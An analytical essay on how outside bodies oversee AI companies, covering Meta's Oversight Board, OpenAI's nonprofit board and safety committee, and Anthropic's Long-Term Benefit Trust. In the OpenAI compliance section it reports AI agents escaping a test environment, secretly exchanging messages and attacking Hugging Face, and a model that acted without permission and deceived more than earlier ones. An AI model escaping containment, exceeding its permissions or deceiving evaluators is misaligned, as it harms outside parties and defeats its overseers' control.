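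The 2000 agreement partly supported Magnum's position, because it made donations conditional on trustees not disparaging the company and on the parent finding any new trustee reasonably satisfactory. The foundation therefore risked losing income if it criticised its funder, long before anyone tried to change its trustees.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now called Meta, tried to keep the money of its Oversight Board separate from the company's. The board's charter, which Facebook published in 2019, set it up to hear appeals over whether posts should stay on the company's platforms. Meta must carry out the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the board's advice on policy.

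Facebook chose the first four members, who became co-chairs and picked another 16 with the company. Under the charter, a committee of the board selects later candidates and a group of trustees formally appoints them. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision on content. Meta appoints the trustees, which gives it indirect influence over membership.

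Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board in 2019, expecting it to last about six years, and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take this money back if it dislikes a ruling, but the board's members know they will eventually need Meta to refill the trust. Magnum could put pressure on the foundation much faster, because the foundation relied on annual payments.

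The board has ruled against the company in important cases. In May 2021 it found that Facebook could not suspend Donald Trump's accounts indefinitely, because its rules contained no such penalty. Facebook then limited the suspension to two years. But it had not answered seven of the board's 46 questions about the case, and the board could not force it to.

Meta needs the approval of a majority of the trustees and of the board to amend the charter, but it can reduce the board's influence without an amendment because it writes the content rules that the board applies. In January 2025 it announced the end of its US fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. The board, whose members all kept their seats, complained in April that Meta had acted "hastily", but could only recommend that it study the effects.

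### Google's advisory council and DeepMind

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on the ethics of AI. The council had no trust or charter of its own and, unlike OpenAI's safety committee, no authority over management. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it met.

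Google was responding to a revolt over its choice of members, and the council had not yet given any advice that management might have wanted to suppress. But Google could have ended the council just as easily after an unwelcome report.

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014, DeepMind's founders secured a promise of an ethics board, whose members Google never named publicly. The founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one.

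By then DeepMind had little to bargain with, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, already owned it and could refuse its request for independence without losing the company. Alphabet also paid for DeepMind's research and in 2019 had waived £1.1 billion of its debts. Ben & Jerry's had negotiated its board's powers before the sale, when Unilever still needed its agreement.

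## OpenAI's nonprofit board and safety committee, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's founders put a nonprofit board in charge before they had a business, whereas DeepMind's founders sought independence only after selling their company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary, also under the board's control, to raise money. In 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their own seats within days. A year later, under new directors, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped the proposal after two state attorneys general intervened.

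### The original rules

Investors in the subsidiary did not elect the people who ran it. Its operating agreement put the duty to the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit", as quoted by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's later restructuring. Caps limited what investors could earn, and profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, which OpenAI had reserved for the nonprofit to govern.

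The board was self-perpetuating. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article written just after the 2023 crisis, directors could add or remove members by majority vote, and the board was "answerable only to itself". A majority could remove a colleague without waiting for a term to end. These rules protected the board well against outsiders but did not protect a minority of directors from the majority.

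### How three departures made the dismissal possible

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. By that summer, the investor Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had left. The remaining six were three co-founders (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three independent directors (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner).

That November, The New York Times reported that the six members had vetted four candidates for one of the empty seats and could not agree on any of them. Small self-perpetuating boards are prone to this kind of deadlock. With six members, one newcomer could decide which side had a majority, so both sides had a reason to hold out.

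Toner has emphasized the board's access to information more than who sat on it. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. More sympathetic directors would not have solved that problem unless they could also find out what management was doing.

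Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much the vacancies mattered. Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as the board's chair. Their four votes were a majority on the six-member board, but would have been one short on the nine-member board of January 2023. The three directors who left in between seem to have done so for unrelated reasons, so Altman's opponents gained their majority through luck and patience, without appointing anyone.

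### Why the majority gave way

The board announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signers included Sutskever, who had changed sides.

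Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined as new directors.

The appointment rules explain how four directors could dismiss Altman, but not why they gave way. Neither the staff nor Microsoft had a vote, and no outsider had the right to replace the directors. The four could have filled the empty seats with allies that weekend and waited. But if nearly all the staff had left for Microsoft, the directors would have controlled an organisation that could no longer build or restrain anything.

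Employees had reasons to sign the letter besides their opinion of the dismissal. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and would probably have lost that chance if the company collapsed. Toner later said employees had heard that the only options were Altman's return or the company's destruction, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him. Others may have thought the board was wrong, which was reasonable when it would not explain its decision.

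The rules did affect the settlement, because nobody could remove the directors and Altman's supporters therefore needed their agreement. Altman and Brockman came back without board seats, D'Angelo kept his, and the new board ordered an outside investigation. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigators concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

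Altman's supporters thought the outcome corrected a mistake by four directors who had nearly destroyed the organisation they were supposed to look after. The opposing view is that the board existed to withstand this kind of pressure and failed the first time it tried. *Non-profit motives* leaned towards the second view, concluding that a structure designed to resist investors now seemed unworkable.

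The board's later actions are a better test of whether it had been captured. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new company run the business while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more control than any minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). At the time of the proposal, Altman and D'Angelo were the only directors who had served before the crisis.

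The OpenAI board's offer to give up its power over management suggests capture but doesn't prove it. OpenAI needed enormous amounts of capital, and directors could sincerely have believed that the mission would fail without it. We also don't know how Toner and McCauley would have voted on the offer, because they never faced that choice.

### The attorneys general step in

State attorneys general supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan in October 2024. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, also reviewed the plan because OpenAI had its headquarters and charitable assets in California.

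In a letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its board had decided in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, after "serious deliberation" and talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings said the change followed "engagement and prompting" by the two offices, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The two accounts are compatible, but the board had been ready to give up control before the attorneys general became involved.

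OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's initial stake at 26% and Microsoft's at roughly 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. Class N shares give the Foundation alone the right to appoint the company's directors.

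The California Attorney General (2025) set out the conditions in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Delaware secured similar commitments. The main ones on governance were:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors | Only the Foundation appoints them, and it can remove them | The Foundation's board can choose to give up its Class N shares |
| Safety and security decisions | Company directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests | Which decisions count as safety and security |
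| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | It stays under the Foundation and can halt a release | Its size and most of its membership |
| Separate directors | Within a year, two Foundation directors stay off the company's board | Who they are and how long they serve |
| Foundation directors | They owe their duties to the mission and the public | Who chooses them, for how long, and who can remove them |
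| Major changes | California gets 21 days' notice | The attorney general has no automatic veto |

The rule on safety decisions is stricter than ordinary public benefit law, under which directors balance profit against a public purpose. But it is narrower than OpenAI's old operating agreement, which put the mission first in everything. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, directors may still weigh investors' interests in decisions about lobbying, for example. The coalition also regretted that the nonprofit no longer governs AGI itself, though its powers over safety would cover some of the same decisions.

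The company also needs the Foundation's prior written consent to sell itself, change its stated mission or create most new kinds of voting shares. The Missouri Baptist Convention relied on similar clauses to win its cases against two of its agencies. The consent requirement protects the Foundation from the company, but it does not help if the Foundation's own directors agree to the change.

### What shareholders can still do

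Only the Foundation can appoint company directors, and it can remove them. Not For Private Gain found that the company's shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months.

This power would be hard to use at first. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares. That percentage falls as the company issues new shares and the Foundation's stake shrinks. If the stake fell to 15%, they would need about 78%.

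Shareholders could remove two thirds of the board in just over a year by voting twice, but the Foundation would choose every replacement. So they have less power than Air Products had at Airgas, where it could put its own candidates on the board. The threat of removal may still make a director more reluctant to vote for an expensive delay. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted reports that OpenAI might sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's rights would survive.

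### The safety committee's powers

The SSC began as an advisory group that made recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) announced it that May with nine members. Four were directors, including Taylor, who chaired it, and Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee an organisation that he ran. The other five were senior employees, among them the heads of preparedness and security.

That September the safety committee became an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman left the committee. Its other members were D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command.

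The 2025 conditions let the SSC require safety measures, including halting a release, even if a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the SSC "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

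A resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024 sets out the details of this authority, but OpenAI has not published it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the SSC must approve, for example, a dangerous internal test or a military contract. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum has no similar rule for changes to the committee's membership. A majority on the Foundation's board could probably change the committee's decisions more easily by replacing its members than by cutting its powers.

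Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release.

### Who chooses the Foundation's directors

The Foundation appoints the company's board, so whoever fills the Foundation's own seats ultimately controls both boards. Neither attorney general's conditions set out how those seats are filled. They leave in place the old rule that a majority of the directors can add or remove members, and they don't require fixed terms, staggered terms or cause for removal.

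If that rule still applies, six members of an 11-member board could remove and replace the other five in a single meeting. The conditions would not prevent this as long as the Foundation still had two directors who were not on the company's board and one of them chaired the SSC. The memorandum names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but does not guarantee that he will stay.

Most of the people with this power also sit on the company's board. The Foundation had nine directors in October 2025, Neowin reported, and all but Kolter were to serve on both boards. Summers left the next month. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY, later joined both boards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board in September 2026. His appointment brought the Foundation to 11 directors, nine of whom also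 sit on the company's board.

OpenAI says that sharing directors avoids "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because Toner's main complaint was that the old board did not know what the company was doing, and directors who attend company meetings should know more. But they can also come to see the company's plans as their own. Nine of the 11 members of the Foundation's board are also company directors, so when the board considers whether a company director has neglected the mission, they are judging themselves and their closest colleagues.

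Not For Private Gain warned that if the shared directors became loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire would mean almost nothing. The attorneys general responded to this risk with annual training on directors' separate duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers.

A majority of the company's board must also be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies. Vélez and Vince both run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers. A stricter definition of independence might have excluded them, though the customer relationships don't show that either would put OpenAI's revenue ahead of safety.

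The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company's growth, because it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would reward the Foundation for favouring speed over caution. The money would go to charity, so directors who wanted to fund good causes could feel this pressure even if they had nothing to gain personally.

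### How long the conditions can last

California's memorandum has no end date, and only written consent from both sides can terminate it. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The attorney general can therefore go to court over the mission itself, which the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's could not do.

To keep the attorney general informed, members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. If OpenAI proposes a major change, the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense.

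The notice clause gives the attorney general 21 days' notice of a change, which then goes ahead unless her office acts. A charter clause requiring her consent would instead block the change by default. Jennings has said her office is "not shy" about going to court, but suing one of the world's most valuable companies at three weeks' notice would be a serious step for any state official.

Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors will inherit these agreements. A successor who cared less could skip meetings, let deadlines pass or agree to end the memorandum. Voters in the two states therefore choose who enforces the agreements, but they will rarely choose an attorney general because of OpenAI.

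Several of the Foundation's rights last only while it holds its Class N shares. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up those shares. Its directors would still owe a legal duty to the mission, and an attorney general could challenge them for breaching it if they gave up the shares without a good reason.

### Compliance up to September 2026

Most public information about compliance comes from critics or from OpenAI itself. Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring, but its September 2026 review gave OpenAI some credit. The review cited Kolter's testimony, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Kolter also said that the committee's requests for more information had held up other releases and that nobody had resisted its decisions.

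This is better evidence than the memorandum's terms, because Kolter was describing powers the committee had used. But he was describing his own committee's work, and neither the models nor the reasons for the delays are public. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the SSC, or that the SSC has not yet asked for anything management badly wanted to refuse.

A more serious test of OpenAI's oversight began that summer. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the testing on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and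 resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

These were decisions about safety and security, so the mission-only rule should have applied to any that reached the company's board. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. That would be useful, but the committee cannot do much to prevent an attack if it learns of such problems only afterward.

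Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the SSC, whose members are all part-time directors, had any staff of its own. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had not appointed a chief executive. The Foundation could probably fix the staffing problem itself, because the memorandum requires the company to supply the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

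The coalition also complained about the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025, so it did not mention the SSC's power to halt a release. In August OpenAI said it would revise the framework.

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs until late August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said that a new model, Astra, was the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were strong enough for a release. The post describes the tests behind this conclusion in detail but does not mention the SSC.

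### Paul Christiano joins the Foundation's board

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He was a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation when he joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both OpenAI boards, but the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board. He will not work on OpenAI matters or any model evaluations in his government role.

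In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He thought the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by results they can verify.

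A captured board would have had little reason to choose someone with Christiano's views for its safety committee, unless it wanted to benefit from his reputation without giving him influence. He has one of 11 votes on the Foundation's board and, if the SSC's other members have not changed, one of five on the SSC. Three of those five members also sit on the company's board, so Kolter and Christiano cannot halt a release without persuading at least one of them.

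The appointment is also relevant to the rule about separate directors, which had a deadline of 28 October 2026. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors who do not serve on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano meet that condition. But California required "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the SSC's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

If "current" means serving when OpenAI signed the memorandum, Christiano does not count, because he was not yet a director. This stricter reading fits OpenAI's description of its structure, in which a second Foundation director will "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. But "current" could also mean anyone on the board at the deadline. When the Foundation announced the appointment, it linked it to the attorneys general's conditions but did not claim that it fulfilled them.

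The stricter reading could change who controls the SSC. If D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman left the company's board but stayed on the SSC, three of its five members would serve only the Foundation.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

Less than three weeks after Christiano's appointment, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model gave up on tasks less readily than earlier versions, but OpenAI had to weigh this strength against the model's tendency to act without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reported that the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than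 earlier models.

Jackson praised the decision but objected that a private company was making it, apparently alone. Neither account mentions the SSC, and Jain is an employee, not a committee member. The SSC therefore has no documented role in the best-known case of OpenAI withholding a model for safety reasons.

The Safety and Security Committee may have played a role anyway. Kolter testified that the committee's questions had delayed models without a formal request, and managers who expect a refusal have a reason to withdraw a model before asking for approval. But management could have made the same decision without the committee. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing when the committee first saw the test results and what it asked for.

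## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's Foundation appoints every director of the company it oversees. Anthropic gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the power to eventually elect most of its directors. When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, the trust had five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. By November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public, four of the five had left. Directors elected by the trust had also gained a majority of the board, then lost it less than six weeks later when one of them resigned.

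### The 2023 design

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. When it introduced the trust, Anthropic argued that this legal status lets directors protect the public but gives them little reason to do so. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and many companies also pay directors in shares. An AI disaster could hurt people who, unlike customers and suppliers, never had a chance to negotiate with the developer.

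Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which it called a different kind of stockholder. The trust holds its own class of stock, Class T, which has no economic value but lets it elect and remove some of the directors. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who helped design the arrangement call it the company's main innovation. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which serves a goal instead of named beneficiaries, and its goal is the same as the company's. Trustees must also receive notice of certain major actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's account of the charter, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model.

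The number of directors the trust could elect would grow as time passed and Anthropic raised money, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic chose a gradual increase because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure. It also thought that young companies work best when they have few people to consult, and that checks matter more as a company's effects on society grow. Recent investors received their own board seat at the same time.

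Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust's designers wanted short terms so that trustees would regularly re-evaluate one another. If a simple majority decides elections, three trustees who agree can force out the other two within a year by declining to re-elect them, even without the power to remove them mid-term.

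Trustees own no shares in Anthropic and are paid only for their time. The 2023 announcement said simply that they would elect future trustees. When Anthropic (2026) named a new trustee in January 2026, it added that they do so "in consultation with Anthropic". Consultation is much weaker than a veto, but it gives managers a regular chance to influence who oversees them.

Most changes to the trust would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. Anthropic also included a "failsafe" that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats. Anthropic reasoned that people rarely get such a structure right on the first attempt. The failsafe would protect the company from foolish trustees, but stockholders could also use it against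 trustees who did their job well.

### Could stockholders overrule the trust?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, published the best-known criticism of this design in 2024. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything Anthropic's stockholders disliked. Anthropic had not said how large a supermajority stockholders needed to override the trust, and outsiders didn't know who held the votes. An override needing 95% of votes would almost never succeed, but two large investors and the founders might easily reach 60%.

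Stein-Perlman also pointed out that the trust agreement could be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who had held enough of its stock for long enough. If trustees neglected the public, those entitled to sue them would mostly be the people the trust was supposed to restrain. At OpenAI, by contrast, state attorneys general can enforce the conditions they negotiated.

Stein-Perlman then resolved some of these questions by obtaining Anthropic's charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, from the State of Delaware. The charter tied the growth of the trust's power partly to fundraising, with one milestone at $6 billion, and set the thresholds for an override. An automated check in Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026) found that, a year after the trust reached its full powers, the charter could be amended to weaken the trust by either of two routes, one depending on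 75% of the founders' voting common stock and the other requiring 85% of all voting power.

These figures show that the criticism was only partly right. Outside investors could not easily have overruled the trust, because holders of just over 15% of the votes could block the second route. But the founders' shares carried much more voting weight than anyone else's, so the trust was weakest against the people running the company.

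Anthropic has since rewritten the charter, adopting a new version in September 2026. According to loops, this version contained no stockholder override, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stock. Loops therefore presumed that the override was in the trust agreement, which was still private on 7 October 2026. The trust also appeared to be party to a private voting agreement, which might require it to choose directors in a particular way.

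### Nine trustees in three years

Nine people have served on the trust since 2023:

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | September 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Security and technology research | September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | September 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | International development | September 2023 | January 2026 |
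| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism organisations | September 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and foreign affairs | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics and central banking | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysics | October 2026 | Still serving |

The trust was at full strength for only about three months. Matheny, who ran the research institute RAND Corporation, left to avoid conflicts with its policy work. Christiano left for a government job in AI safety and has since joined OpenAI's nonprofit board. The three remaining trustees took more than a year to add Fontaine, and the trust has had at most four members since Matheny left. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs filled one of two empty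 seats when he joined in October 2026.

Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was a trustee for less than seven months. In August 2026 he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and co-founder (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). For most of his time as a trustee, the trust had only three members, so he held a third of the votes in a body that was supposed to be independent of management.

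The move exposes a gap in the rules, because a ban on owning shares does not stop a trustee from hoping for a well-paid job at the company. A minimum wait between leaving the trust and joining the company would reduce this risk. The move does not show that Cuéllar favoured the company while he was a trustee. When he joined the trust, he was planning to return to Stanford University that summer.

### Late and empty board seats

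The trust was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* notes that Anthropic did not announce the choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. The trust elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined the board in February 2026, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, followed in April. Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment gave trust-appointed directors a majority on the seven-member board.

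The trust reached this majority 17 months before the four-year deadline that Anthropic set in 2023. But according to Longterm Wiki's check, the trust gained its full powers in November 2024, after the company passed its fundraising milestone. If so, the trustees could have elected a majority about 17 months earlier than they did.

It was also unclear which four directors Anthropic was counting. The announcements for Kreps and Hastings said the trust chose them, but Liddell's did not. Loops concludes by elimination that the trust elected Liddell. Kingston, a business ethics professor, thinks Anthropic more likely counted Daniela Amodei. That would have put a founder who helps run the company in one of the trust's four seats, leaving only three for directors from outside management.

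Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026, 38 days after the trust gained its majority. By loops' count, this left the board with three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so the stockholders' side would have won any vote that divided the two groups. The trustees could have restored their majority by naming a replacement, but the seat was still empty on 7 October.

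Finding a suitable director for one of the world's most valuable companies takes time, and many candidates have conflicts of interest. The trust was also short of members itself. But its main power is to fill board seats, so the trustees weakened their own side by delaying, presumably without meaning to. Presidents have done this deliberately on US regulatory commissions, leaving seats empty to weaken their opponents.

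### Has the trust drifted?

Christiano and Matheny were the trustees with the most direct expertise in dangerous AI. Stein-Perlman wrote that it could be "quite concerning" if both had left and the trust was not replacing them with other safety experts. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston wrote that the trust still covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but had lost expertise in alignment and the risk of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's filing for its public offering in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

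Both safety experts left for reasons connected with their other work, so the trustees didn't push them out. The trustees then chose four new members, none of whom had made a career in AI safety. This fits the mathematical models in which a committee that chooses its own members drifts without anyone planning it.

Anthropic presents the change as an improvement. It says the trust's membership reflects the likely effects of AI on global health, international security and society. When Cuéllar joined, Shah argued that the trust needed people who understood competition between nations. Anthropic emphasised Bernanke's leadership of the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis when it introduced him, and said he would contribute to its economic research.

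There is a good case for recruiting trustees more broadly. Their main job is to choose directors, and people who have led large institutions may judge candidates better than an alignment researcher would. They can also ask specialists for advice. Bernanke, a former Fed chair with a Nobel Prize, has little need to please an AI company, while a researcher might hope to work for one. Broader recruitment also made the trust less dependent on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has influenced much of AI safety research. The new trustees are not indifferent to extreme risks either. Kingston points out that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the danger of superhuman AI.

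But the trust could have broadened its expertise and still included a safety specialist. The filing still calls for trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and only AI safety is now missing. The directors the trust has chosen also come mainly from business and government. If neither the trustees nor these directors can assess a technical claim about a dangerous model, they will have to rely on outside advisers or on the managers they are supposed to oversee. The trustees could easily close this gap by giving the trust's fifth seat to a safety specialist.

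This is reasonable evidence of drift in expertise but weak evidence of capture, which would require the trust to start serving management or investors. Cuéllar's new job is the most worrying sign. Stubbs also had a minor earlier connection with Anthropic, having helped Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences get access to AI models including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The trustees' votes would be better evidence, but the trust does not have to make public filings.

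### The share classes at the public offering

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Economic rights |
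|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the other directors | None |
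| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The trust therefore elects four of the seven directors, and the founders can normally decide who holds the other three seats. Public investors cannot outvote the founders however many shares they buy. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that these investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

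The founders' voting power no longer depends on how much stock they own. Each of the seven holds about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company, but their Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the vote, which issuing more stock cannot dilute. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes.

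The trust can restrain the company only through the directors it elects. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, nevertheless describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. On the day trading began, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asked who "actually gets to say no" when the company's mission and commercial interests conflict. Under these rules, the trust's four directors could say no if they were all in office and voted together.

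The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. Both joined the board in 2026, and neither comes from AI research. If Kingston is right that Liddell does not hold one of the trust's seats, the trust chose only one of the committee's two members. OpenAI's safety committee can halt the release of a model, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, mentions no such power for Anthropic's committee.

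Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so its committee for nominating directors doesn't have to be independent. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board, on the committee. The trust can still elect its own directors, but a founder now has an official role in finding candidates for the board.

### Who can overrule the trust now?

Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees probably take part through Class E shares, since these carry votes only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". This would differ from the override Anthropic described in 2023, when a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust. In practice, that supermajority would have included large investors. Public investors now hold too few votes to threaten the trust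 without the founders.

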